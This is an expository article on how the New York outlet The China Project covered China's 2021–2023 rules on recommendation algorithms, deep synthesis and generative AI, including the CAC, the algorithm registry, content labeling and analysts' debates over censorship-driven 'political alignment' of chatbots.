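# The China Project's coverage of China's algorithm and AI rules, 2021–2023

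## The outlet, the regulator and the three sets of rules

The China Project was an English-language news company in New York that covered China from 2016 to 2023, for most of those years under the name SupChina. In its last three years, it reported on three sets of new Chinese rules on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). The first dealt with software that recommends content and assigns work, the second with synthetic media such as deepfakes, and the third with generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's central internet regulator, led the drafting of all three. English-language readers had few places to learn about them. The lawyers Schildkraut and Zhang (2023) remarked in *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations* that the Western press had paid more attention to plans in Brussels and Washington than to rules China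 had already adopted.

### From SupChina to The China Project

Anla Cheng, a Chinese-American career investor in China, founded the company. Semafor's *A former employee's complaint prompts Republican calls to investigate The China Project* (2022) gives the founding year as 2015, but the company dated its start to 2016, when it launched a single daily newsletter. The dates could both be correct if the company was set up before it launched the newsletter.

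SupChina became The China Project on 1 September 2022. The China Project (2022) explained that the old name no longer conveyed the seriousness of the subject. By its own count, the company then reached more than 2 million people a month and published over 2,000 articles and 200 podcast episodes a year. Its best-known programme was the Sinica Podcast, Kaiser Kuo's weekly interview show, which it had acquired.

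According to The China Project's *Why we care*, its readers included business people, diplomats, government employees and academics, as well as younger readers in the Chinese diaspora and the Global South. It raised money from subscriptions, private investors and a crowdfunding campaign that sold shares to the public. Paid membership began in December 2017 at $8.88 a month, while the Monday-to-Thursday emails stayed free, according to its *About our membership program* (2017). Five years later it had three tiers. The cheapest, at $120 a year, gave access to paywalled articles and podcast transcripts. The middle tier went from $250 to $1,000 and was for investment analysts, money managers, government researchers and investigative journalists who needed to understand Chinese regulations and companies. The China Project was therefore selling its explanations of regulation partly to people with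 money at stake in the rules. The top tier, at $5,000, added private calls with analysts and commissioned research.

The China Project ran short news items on the rules in its daily newsletters and longer analysis by staff and outside contributors. Sinica guests also discussed the rules at length in interviews that the company transcribed. *China's Big Tech crackdown*, also from The China Project, is an interactive timeline of the "tech crackdown", the press's name for the wave of regulatory action against Chinese internet companies that began in late 2020. Readers could filter it by ten government bodies, nine sectors and seven official justifications, from antitrust to "burden on children". It had no category for algorithms or AI, so an entry on the algorithm rules would have had to go under something like content regulation or workers' rights.

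The company replaced its former name, SupChina, with "The China Project" in its old articles, apparently with a bulk search-and-replace, so the name on a page doesn't show whether the page predates the change. The China Project's *Editor's Note for Wednesday, August 24, 2022* (2022) now tells subscribers that the name is changing "from The China Project to The China Project". The crackdown timeline credits The China Project with a guide from 2 August 2021, when the outlet was still called SupChina.

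The surviving coverage of the three sets of rules consists mainly of a news article on the algorithm rules, the crackdown guide and timeline, and contributed articles and Sinica transcripts on generative AI. The outlet may also have covered subjects on which no article was found.

### Accusations from Washington and Beijing

In October 2022 lawyers for Shannon Van Sant, who had been SupChina's business editor for about two months in 2020, sent a complaint to the US Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. In a sworn declaration, Van Sant described clashes with her editors over human rights stories and an instruction from Cheng to promote a book by Peter Walker, an American consultant whom Chinese state media liked. She also said that Cheng, after talking with a science association in Beijing, told staff they had to protect a Chinese scientist under investigation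 in the United States. The lawyers also cited an investor, Clarence Kwan, who had held a title in a diaspora association that later became part of the Communist Party's "United Front" influence network. On this basis they stated a "reasonable belief" that the company was acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith took up the case.

Jeremy Goldkorn, the editor-in-chief, replied in The China Project's *A response to baseless allegations* (2022). He wrote that the company had hired Van Sant to write about business but had also let her write about human rights. He said that Cheng had left the decision on the Walker interview to the editors, who never published one, and that no investor or executive had ever tried to steer the coverage for political purposes. He also called the complaint racist, arguing that it rested on the Asian ethnicity of the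 founder and half the staff. Kwan told Semafor that the title had been honorary and unpaid.

Ben Smith, who reported the story there, thought the declaration contained no strong evidence of a Chinese government role. James Palmer of *Foreign Policy*, who had criticised the outlet's human rights coverage, also saw no evidence for the foreign-agent charge. It is harder to dismiss the milder suspicion that the outlet's political leaning affected its coverage. Smith placed it on the pro-engagement side of the American debate, and such a leaning can influence how a journalist reads a Chinese regulation without any request from Beijing.

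Beijing also had complaints about the outlet and had blocked its site since July 2018. In 2022 the state-run tabloid *Global Times* denounced the company as a "West-backed anti-China organization" after it published an article on Chinese social media comments about Ukraine. According to Goldkorn, the CAC, whose rules the outlet was explaining to readers, publicly accused it that year of working for the US government, with money from the National Endowment for Democracy and George Soros.

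### The closure

The company announced its closure on Monday 6 November 2023. China Briefing's *The China Project Media Company Announces Closure* gives that date, and Wang, Han and Patrick, in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*, also say the statement was published that Monday. Hale (2023), writing from Taipei in *'The China Project' media shuts, blaming 'politically-motivated attacks'*, says Tuesday, probably because of the time difference. Accounts that place the announcement in 2024 are wrong.

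Why it closed is a little less clear. In The China Project's *Some sad news*, Goldkorn, Kuo, Cheng and the chief executive, Bob Guterma, wrote that accusations in both countries had brought "enormous legal costs" and had put off investors, advertisers and sponsors. They said subscriptions were growing but could not yet support the company, and a source of funding had fallen through that week. In remarks in BusinessLIVE's *The China Project media company shuts* (2023), Guterma instead emphasized that investor interest had "dropped off precipitously" over six months because of "economic and geopolitical headwinds".

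These explanations overlap, but politics cannot be the only one. By the time Semafor reported the Van Sant complaint and the accusations from Washington became public, the company's own regulatory filings already indicated that it was running out of money.

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The outlet's timeline described the CAC in one line as the central internet regulator in charge of data security and censorship, "founded in 2014". Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* dates the body to May 2011, when it began as the State Internet Information Office. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* treats that office as a predecessor whose Chinese name the CAC still uses, and traces its origins to the Communist Party's propaganda system.

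The CAC is formally both a state and a Party body. It is the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping. Zhuang Rongwen, its director while all three sets of rules were made, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The overlap is visible in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), where the text opens with the name of the state office and the web page's title carries the name of the Party commission's office.

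DigiChina notes growing support for treating merged bodies like the CAC as administrative agencies when they do the state's work, but state work and Party work are often hard to tell apart. A company dealing with the CAC may not know whether the agency is acting for the state or the Party, or to whom it answers.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the CAC used this position. In his account, the agency pushed its concerns up to the Party's Central Committee, wrote the drafts with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then brought those ministries in as co-signatories on the final text. Their signatures added political support and widened the means of enforcement. The CAC was slower to gain technical skill. When its officials first met companies to discuss their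 algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the detail that the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors.

### Departmental rules and laws

All three texts are departmental rules, not laws in the strict Chinese sense. Laws come from the legislature, the National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies of similar rank can issue only departmental rules, and China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classifies the algorithm rules as such. All three sets were issued as numbered orders signed by agency heads.

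The texts reflect the rules' rank below laws and administrative regulations. Each opens by naming the laws it is based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, the English version of the algorithm rules published by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), Article 2 defers to any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise. The rules' own fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum was worth about $14,000 in mid-2023, a negligible sum for a large platform. The more serious threats are the power to suspend a service and the heavier penalties in the underlying laws.

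Departmental rules do have the advantage of speed. The CAC approved the algorithm rules at an internal office meeting less than twelve weeks after the draft came out. The generative AI rules took six weeks from draft to approval, and the deep synthesis rules took nine months.

Sheehan argues that specific requirements shape how companies build and release their products. He grants that some foreign commentators' view of all such rules as empty has a basis in reality, since Xi and the Party can ignore them. His argument seems right about companies, because an obligation to label a video or file a form changes what engineers do, even if the same text would never restrain the Party.

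### What the rules require

| | 2022 algorithm rules | Deep synthesis rules | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Publication | 4 January 2022 (signed 31 December 2021) | 11 December 2022 (signed 25 November) | July 2023 (signed 10 July) |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Issuing bodies | CAC; State Administration for Market Regulation; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | CAC; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |
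| Subject | Software that selects, ranks or generates content, or assigns work | Making or altering text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes with algorithms | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Main duties | Promote "mainstream" values; let users switch off recommendations; protect workers under algorithmic scheduling; no unreasonable price discrimination | Check users' real identities; review inputs and outputs; label content that could mislead; prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Keep banned content out of the output; use lawful data and models; improve training data; label images and video |

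Some writers date the algorithm rules to 2021, when officials signed them, and others to 2022, when they were published. The deep synthesis rules had a similar gap, and OpenAI happened to release ChatGPT during it, five days after officials signed the rules and eleven days before the text appeared on the CAC's website.

The rules' subjects overlap heavily. Deepfakes were the original worry behind the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), but its definition of "deep synthesis" also includes question-and-answer dialogue. The provisions therefore covered Chinese online chatbots from the day they took effect. The CAC still wanted a third set of rules. According to Sheehan, this was because the deep synthesis rules, built around deepfakes and labels, suited large language models badly and left out services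 that run offline.

### One registry for all three

The algorithm registry, which the 2022 rules created, links the three sets of rules. It is an online filing system for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could sway what people think or get them to act together.

Articles 24 to 26 of the algorithm rules set out the filing procedure. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to make public. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its local counterpart has thirty working days to register the filing, issue a number and publish it. If the papers are incomplete, it must refuse the filing and explain why within the same period. The provider then displays the number on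 its website or app with a link to the public entry. It must update the filing within ten working days of any change to the filed information, and cancel it within twenty working days of shutting the service down. A provider that submits false papers can lose its registration and, in serious cases, be fined.

Formally, this is a filing rather than a licence, because the only test in Article 25 is completeness. The disclosures are still fairly detailed, and providers must tell the regulator which datasets they used to train an algorithm. The public sees only a reduced version of the file. Companies must register each algorithm separately, so some have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

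The later rules refer back to these procedures. Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers to file under the 2022 rules and extends the duty to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology. Article 13 requires app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have filed. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), would have required a filing and a security assessment before any public launch. Article 17 of the final text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), keeps both requirements but, like the 2022 rules, limits them to services with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation.

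## The algorithm rules as part of the tech crackdown

The China Project's staff presented the algorithm rules as part of a campaign against internet companies, but also as rules that mostly protected users and workers. These readings are compatible, since a government can act against companies on behalf of their customers. Both date back to the summer of 2021, before the rules were finalized.

On 2 August, The China Project (2021) published its primer on the tech crackdown. It sorted events into antitrust cases, a data security overhaul and a check on capitalist "excess". It also reported three explanations from analysts: Beijing might be steering the economy away from consumer apps and towards semiconductors and other strategic industries, agencies might be competing for influence, or officials might be responding to public anger about overwork, schooling and housing costs. It listed gaming,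 advertising, healthcare and real estate as likely next targets, but not algorithms. The CAC released its draft algorithm rules 25 days later.

### The ninth of nineteen crackdowns

Jeremy Goldkorn wrote about the draft the same day, in The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, August 27, 2021* (2021). He saw a clear political concern ("Like people, algorithms must be censored") but thought many of the rules were sensible and would also suit the United States, home of Facebook and Amazon. He took his summary from a Twitter thread by Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China. All the points he quoted were protections for people profiled by apps, children, drivers or shoppers. He had shown similar sympathy a month earlier, writing in The China Project's *Editor’s note for Thursday, July 29, 2021* (2021) that a benevolent dictator of the United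 States "would surely consider destroying Facebook".

The China Project's *China's Red New Deal* (2021), first published on 9 September and updated on 26 October, is a guide to 19 crackdowns. It lists "companies that make heavy use of algorithms" ninth, between firms seeking US stock listings and cloud providers. The name "Red New Deal" referred to the promise to reduce inequality, the communist reasoning behind it, and the companies that would bleed. The one-paragraph entry on algorithms attributes some of the rules to "old-fashioned censorship" and compares many others to Western arguments against Big Tech.

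That paragraph did not mention that the rules were still a draft. It says that China "has issued unprecedented rules" and calls them "new cyberspace guidelines". DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) records that the public could comment until 26 September, more than two weeks after the guide first appeared. The CAC did not approve the final version until 16 November, three weeks after the guide's update. Goldkorn's note had also said "new rules". Other outlets were more careful. Goh (2021), in *China swoops on algorithms in latest tech clampdown*, wrote "draft rules" for Reuters, and Fortune (2021) wrote "proposed rules". The guide's entry on US listings called a different set of data rules "draft", so the staff did make the distinction elsewhere.

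The slip mattered because the final rules differed from the draft. According to the summary of changes published with the translation by Toner and colleagues, the final version added protections for the elderly, a ban on algorithmic fake news and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. It dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The maximum fine more than tripled from 30,000 yuan.

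### Seven requirements and the legal text

The China Project reported the final rules on 4 January 2022, the day they came out, in *Beijing’s cyber watchdog issues new data and algorithm rules*. A Hoover Institution reading list credits the article to Chang Che, the company's business and technology staff writer. This time the outlet described the rules' status correctly, as "finalized" and "first proposed in August". The article covered the algorithm rules together with new security reviews for companies listing abroad, under the line that the winter for platform companies was "only getting colder". Che acknowledged the ban on "harmful" political information, but wrote that most of the algorithm rules were there to protect users and employees from "rapacious behavior" and might appeal to Americans and Europeans. He listed seven requirements, "among many other[s]".

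| What the January article listed | What the final text requires | Fine in the rules themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| An option to turn off personalisation and opt out of recommendations | Article 17: either a version that does not target the user's characteristics or an off switch | Yes |
| No different prices for different users | Article 21: no *unreasonable* differences in prices or terms based on users' habits and preferences | No |
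| Removal of personal information | Article 17: users can choose or delete the tags that drive their recommendations | Yes |
| Conspicuous information on how algorithms work and affect users' rights | Article 16: conspicuous notice of the service, and "suitable" disclosure of how it works. Article 17: an explanation where the effect on users' rights is major | Yes |
| Protection of minors from addiction, and access to healthy information | Article 18: the same, plus a ban on pushing content that could lead minors into unsafe conduct | No |
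| Attention to the needs of the elderly | Article 19: the same, plus action against online fraud | No |
| No exploitation of workers; attention to pay, rest and vacation | Article 20: protection of workers' lawful rights to pay, rest and vacation, and suitable algorithms for assigning orders, pay and hours | No |

All seven entries have a basis in the text, and those on minors and the elderly are accurate, but the one on prices has an error that would matter to a company. Article 21 bans only "unreasonable" price differences, and the rules never define the word. It was already in the August draft, and even in the wording that Goldkorn had quoted from Schaefer. Paul Triolo, then a senior fellow at the Paulson Institute, explained in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the target was platforms that used personal data to estimate how much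 each customer would pay, and charged more to repeat buyers or owners of expensive phones. A discount for first-time customers may well be legal.

The entry on personal information is also too broad. Users can delete tags, the labels an app attaches to them, but Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out in the same DigiChina piece that tags are only a small part of how an app like Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, chooses its videos. Viewing times, followed accounts and clicked links are at least as important, and she doubted that Douyin could show users that data concisely even if it wanted to. She expected that the only real option would be to turn personalisation off, and that few people would want to. TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022), published about two weeks after the rules took effect, reported that Douyin, Baidu, Taobao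 and WeChat all had a switch for this.

The last column of the table points to a weakness that Che's article did not mention. Article 31 sets fines for breaking the clauses on notice, opting out and tags. Article 32 leaves breaches of the clauses on prices, minors, the elderly and workers to whatever other laws and rules provide. (A general ban on addictive algorithms, in Article 8, does carry a fine.)

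Saying that half the rules were about protecting people fits the text better than saying they "mostly" were. All seven items come from the chapter titled "User Rights Protection". The chapter before it is longer and covers, among other things, "mainstream" values on front pages and in trending lists, databases for spotting banned content, and permits for news. By a rough count, eight of the seventeen articles that set out providers' main duties (Articles 6 to 22) protect users or workers, six deal mainly with content, and three deal with management systems, transparency and competition. Schaefer, quoted in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022), estimated that half the rules dealt with consumer rights and half with tighter content control.

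Che also named only the CAC as the issuer. Three other bodies issued the rules with it, as both Sixth Tone's *China’s New Algorithm Rules Take Aim at Big Tech Companies* and Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) reported the same day. One of the three, the State Administration for Market Regulation, is China's antitrust authority, and its addition as an issuer probably explains the new article on monopolistic behaviour. Mentioning it would have supported The China Project's presentation of the rules as part of a campaign against Big Tech.

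### The registry, the security assessments and fake news

The January list omitted the algorithm registry, the security assessments and the fake-news ban, all of which mattered a good deal for control of information. Article 27 requires any service that must register to assess its own security, and Article 28 lets regulators carry out their own assessments and set deadlines for fixing problems. Article 13 bans made-up news, and it also bans spreading news from any organisation outside a scope set by the state, even if the news is accurate.

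Sixth Tone and Xinhua both reported the fake-news ban but did not mention the registry. Sheehan and Du (2022) wrote in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that the filing requirement went "largely unremarked upon at the time". But Rogier Creemers, a Leiden University scholar of Chinese technology law, had mentioned it in DigiChina's piece on the draft, and TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022) led with it.

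The CAC published the registry's first 30 filings on 12 August 2022. The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), covers 24 companies. Seventeen of the algorithms personalise recommendations, four search or filter, four rank, three dispatch deliveries or predict their timing, and two generate or convert content. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, a filing number and a sentence or two on what the algorithm is for. Baidu filed a system that finds and deals with illegal material in users' posts. Tencent said it ranked the top stories in its news app using "intervention strategies", which sounds like the human intervention that Article 11 calls for.

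Longer public versions, usually a page each, added little. Sheehan and Du quote Weibo's description of how it ranks trending topics, which an outsider could have guessed. Weibo adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". They found more demanding questions in the registry's user manual, such as whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal data. None of the filings contained code. Schaefer told McGregor that how much code the CAC would get to see was a "big question mark". Four months later, Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry did not appear to give the government direct access to code.

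### What delivery workers got

The clause on workers is the best test of the view that the rules protected people, because its origins are well documented. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces it to a September 2020 investigation by the magazine *Renwu*. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost 98 percent of food delivery in China, and their algorithms assigned orders and set the time allowed for each. Drivers told *Renwu* that they had to speed and run red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and that the apps sent them against traffic or through walls. The article drew more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month. Meituan responded by giving drivers eight minutes of "flexible time". Ele.me added a button that let customers wait five minutes longer, and critics complained that this made customers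 deal with the problem.

In July 2021, seven government bodies, including the CAC, issued guidelines telling platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate" algorithm instead of the "strictest algorithm" and to keep drivers' incomes at or above the minimum wage. The draft algorithm rules, which followed a month later, contained only one provision on workers, which was vague.

Drivers seem to have benefited somewhat. Meituan said in its registry filing that it showed customers the longest of four estimated delivery times, and Ele.me said it did not use the minimum time. These are the companies' own descriptions, but an employee at one of them confirmed that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. It is hard to say how much the algorithm rules contributed, since the July guidelines were more specific and the public anger came first.

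The January article also did not mention that police detained delivery workers who tried to organise strikes themselves. Sheehan and Du describe this as an established pattern, in which the state arrests the organisers and then deals with the grievance. The outlet's staff knew part of the story, since the "Red New Deal" guide mentions the 2020 exposé, Xi's promise to protect couriers and the minimum-wage order. However, the guide lists these under e-commerce companies, seven entries away from algorithms.

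"Protecting workers" fairly describes the clause if it means protection from employers. Creemers made a similar point about the whole draft. He saw growing concern for consumers and employees in recent Chinese legislation, but also care not to give citizens strong, enforceable rights against the state. The draft did not cover algorithms used by government bodies.

That qualification would have improved the January article, whose surviving text quotes no outside analyst. Sixth Tone quoted Schaefer the same day, China Economic Review also carried her comments, and DigiChina had collected the views of Toner, Creemers and Triolo in August. The China Project already knew of two of these analysts, because Goldkorn's August note had quoted Schaefer and Creemers, who called China a "thought and regulatory leader" in many of these fields. But those quotes were tweets about the draft, chosen by an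 editor who already liked much of it.

### Was it a crackdown?

There is a good case for treating the rules as part of the tech crackdown, since they arrived in the middle of it, they applied to the same companies, and the antitrust regulator signed them. Triolo thought the draft fitted the pattern of the past year, which he called an "orgy of regulation". The Council on Foreign Relations connected the final rules to China's antitrust drive. The CAC also enforced them as a campaign. Its order, which DigiChina translated as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, directs inspectors towards large platforms with influence over public opinion. When the first filings came out, Reuters' *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) still described the rules as part of a "broad regulatory crackdown".

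The specialists whom DigiChina (2023) asked to look back on the period were less comfortable with the word "crackdown". A junior fellow at the Asia Society argued that it "erroneously conflates" China's response to problems that every country has with new technology and ordinary, though growing, Chinese censorship. The fellow counted campaigns against video games and "sissy boys" as censorship, and "regulating runaway algorithms" as technology policy.

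The "Red New Deal" guide is open to this objection. It lists algorithms alongside celebrity fan clubs, cosmetics packaging and Macau's casinos, and describes much of the activity as "seemingly directed" by Xi. The algorithm rules are a poor example of the distinction, though, because they both let users switch off recommendations and require platforms to put "mainstream" values on their front pages. A Yale fellow in the same forum cited the front-page requirement as a sign that the CAC wanted more control over tech companies.

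A Leiden lecturer argued that "tech crackdown" was misleading. The lecturer considered "tech" too broad, because robotics, semiconductors and biotech had gone nearly or completely untouched and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. The lecturer also preferred the official term "rectification" to "crackdown", which suggests something temporary, because Beijing had changed its approach permanently. A Trivium analyst said the crackdown was "not a monolithic event" but a collection of separate overhauls, and that it remained very uncertain how the government would supervise algorithms.

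The introduction to The China Project's timeline calls the picture of a clash between the Party and the tech sector a surface impression and says that "the reality is more complicated", since the agencies, sectors and justifications all varied. The August primer likewise describes "many different things bundled together". The later pieces reflect this caveat less and present each new rule as one more step in the crackdown. Treating the rules as part of the crackdown explains well why they came when they did and which companies they hit first. It explains less well how long they would matter. Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* describes a later official campaign, against "information cocoons", in which regulators were again pushing platforms to change what their algorithms recommend.

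## The draft generative AI rules: workable or not

The CAC released its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than a month after the search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot. The China Project's own staff had summarised the algorithm rules, but for this draft the outlet turned to outside specialists, who asked whether a company could obey the text at all. It published Paul Triolo's article *ChatGPT and China* the same week as the draft. Kaiser Kuo recorded a Sinica interview, *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, in late April, and the outlet released it in May.

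### Who the analysts worked for

DigiChina had consulted Triolo on the algorithm draft in 2021. He was by now senior vice president for China at the advisory firm Albright Stonebridge Group, after more than 25 years in the US government. The firm's clients include semiconductor, consumer electronics and social media companies, according to The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*. DGA Group's *Paul Triolo* adds that he has helped leading companies follow AI rules and deal with regulators. His author page at The China Project names his employer but doesn't describe its clients.

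This matters more for his writing on chips than for his writing on the CAC. He criticised US limits on chip sales to China in several other articles for the outlet, and he ends the April article by arguing that those limits may help Chinese companies dominate generative AI at home and in developing countries. A chip maker would welcome that argument, but it is harder to see what a client would gain from his account of censorship.

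Schaefer's employer, Trivium, advises multinational companies and international investors on China. She edits its paid daily newsletter, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer*. Trivium sells explanations of Chinese policy, so it benefits if clients believe that the rules matter and that an expert can make sense of them. Daum, who had no obvious commercial stake, is a legal scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center and founded China Law Translate, a website that had published a translation of the draft.

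Kuo also referred listeners to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum whose contributors included Helen Toner, Rogier Creemers, Matt Sheehan and Yan Luo, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. Toner disclosed there that she sat on OpenAI's board. Triolo also contributed, so the forum is not a fully independent check on The China Project's coverage, but it covers several points the podcast did not.

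### Political alignment

Triolo called the algorithm registry "clearly a precursor" of the new draft. He was right in a literal sense, since Article 6 of DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) requires providers to follow the 2022 filing procedure. He thought officials meant the registry to track algorithms that might cause trouble, but he doubted that they could review the technical details. In the DigiChina forum, he added that the work combined content control with technical knowledge, and that the CAC's Party-supervised censors might not be up to it. Sheehan reported that companies had resorted to metaphors to explain their algorithms to the CAC, which suggests Triolo's doubt was reasonable.

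The article centres on a problem that Triolo named "political alignment". He took the name from "alignment" in AI safety research, the problem of making AI systems serve the goals and values their designers intend. Developers first train a large language model on as much text as they can gather, mostly from the open internet. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use this second stage to get a chatbot to avoid hateful language. Triolo argued that a Chinese company could train on uncensored data and then use the feedback stage to steer the model away from banned subjects, including any discussion of Xi Jinping.

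The alternative was to train only on censored data. Triolo thought this was riskier, because users would bring up banned subjects anyway and a model that had not been trained on them might respond unpredictably. He wrote for DigiChina that the older method of blocking keywords would not work on a system that answers any question almost at once.

Triolo expected political alignment to be the companies' biggest problem in the short term, ahead of access to chips. Engineers who worked on it would have less time to improve how models handle images and sound, use software tools or solve problems as agents. If they made the guardrails too heavy, the models' answers would become predictable and dull. This seems plausible, though American developers also work to keep their models' answers acceptable, so the extra work for Chinese companies is only the political part. Triolo did not estimate how large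 that part was.

Triolo's preferred method also fits badly with the draft. Article 7 covered the data for both stages of training and required all of it to be accurate and comply with Chinese law. A company that trained on uncensored text and corrected the answers afterwards would probably have broken the rule. Triolo told readers that developers would be responsible for the legitimacy of their data, but he did not connect this to his proposal.

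Choices about data have political effects even when nobody is trying to please Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data, where it can influence a model's answers about China. Researchers have also found that two American models, Claude Opus and GPT-4o, answered more favourably to Beijing when the conversation was in Chinese instead of English.

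### The overlap with deep synthesis

The China Project also used the podcast to explain the deep synthesis rules, which had taken effect in January. No separate article on them has turned up. Kuo thought the rules had received little attention partly because people didn't know what "deep synthesis" meant.

He asked how deep synthesis differed from generative AI. Daum said the two hardly differed as the rules defined them, and found it "kind of surprising" that the CAC had updated its rules so quickly. Sheehan, who compared the definitions for DigiChina, found that the new draft reworded the description of the technology and replaced "virtual scenes" with "code" in the list of outputs.

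Schaefer attributed the overlap to Chinese regulators' focus on what an algorithm does rather than the product it is part of. The 2022 rules applied to software that makes recommendations from a constant stream of user data, so a single set of rules could cover both online shopping and couriers' schedules. For the same reason, rules prompted by deepfakes already covered chatbots.

Sheehan argued nearly the opposite in DigiChina, writing that each set of rules targeted a specific application or group of applications, so the CAC had a "whack-a-mole problem" whenever a new one appeared. The two views are compatible because Schaefer was describing the rules' definitions, while Sheehan was mostly describing the duties they imposed, such as labeling, which does not make a chatbot's answer true.

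Schaefer said that the deepfake rules had left out training data, which is slightly wrong. Article 14 in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires providers to manage training data, keep it secure and follow the privacy rules. Toner said more accurately in the DigiChina forum that the existing rules "only touch briefly" on the topic.

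### Nailing Jell-O to the wall

Daum was more interested in how little the content of the rules changed from one set to the next than in the definitions. He recalled Bill Clinton's remark that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. Daum thought Clinton had been right because Beijing has to keep writing new rules, although people now quote the remark to show how badly Clinton underestimated Chinese censorship. Beijing had written separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, instant messaging, e-commerce and algorithms, each time with much the same worries about social stability and misinformation, and more recently about personal data.

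Creemers also observed in DigiChina's forum that the draft's lists of banned content, liability of large providers and security requirements all repeated earlier CAC rules. The pattern has continued. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that on 3 April 2026 the CAC published draft rules for "digital virtual persons" that would require labels and ban programs that could harm children or cause addiction.

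Schaefer compared the regulators to a startup that likes to "fail fast and often". In a one-party system, she said, officials can publish a rule that is unfinished, very broad or not yet enforceable, and revise it later without a political fight. European and American legislators take years to write a law because it is so hard to change afterwards. Daum agreed that the CAC was nimble, but said this was only because it was willing to retreat. He added that new Chinese laws on emerging industries often consist of principles and leave companies room to develop, whereas controls on speech are older than the internet and carry real penalties. Article 5 of the draft treated the provider of a generative AI service as the producer of whatever the service generated.

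Later in the conversation, Daum called the draft a "band aid" and warned against confusing such rules with Beijing's long-term plans. He said foreign governments and media tend to treat every new Chinese document as equally important. His examples of long-term plans were a controlled market for data and the national computing network Schaefer had just described, which would link data centres in eight hubs and send AI training jobs to those with spare capacity.

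That is good advice for news readers, although the patches can add up to something more lasting. Sheehan pointed out that the CAC could write the generative AI draft so quickly because it already had tools like the registry.

### Visible labels and hidden marks

Article 16 of the draft required providers to mark AI-generated images, video and other content under the deep synthesis rules. Daum explained that those rules require two kinds of marking. One is a visible label for the audience, who may otherwise take the content for a photograph or a person's writing. The other is a technical mark, perhaps in the code behind an image, that lets someone trace the content to the tool that produced it.

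The legal texts support this reading. In the final deep synthesis rules, Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public, and Article 16 requires stored logs and a mark that does not interfere with use. The final text does not explain the purpose of this hidden mark, but the draft does in Article 13 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), which says that the provider must be able to identify and trace the content.

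Schaefer doubted that labels would work for text. A chatbot can display a notice that a machine wrote the answer, but a user who copies the answer does not copy the notice. She expected officials to settle the details case by case as they told companies what they had done wrong. Daum wondered whether he would be liable for removing a label if he reposted text Schaefer had copied from a chatbot. Article 18 suggests that he would not, because it bans using "technical measures" to delete, alter or conceal labels, and reposting text that has already lost its label would hardly qualify. Whether Schaefer's copying would count is less clear.

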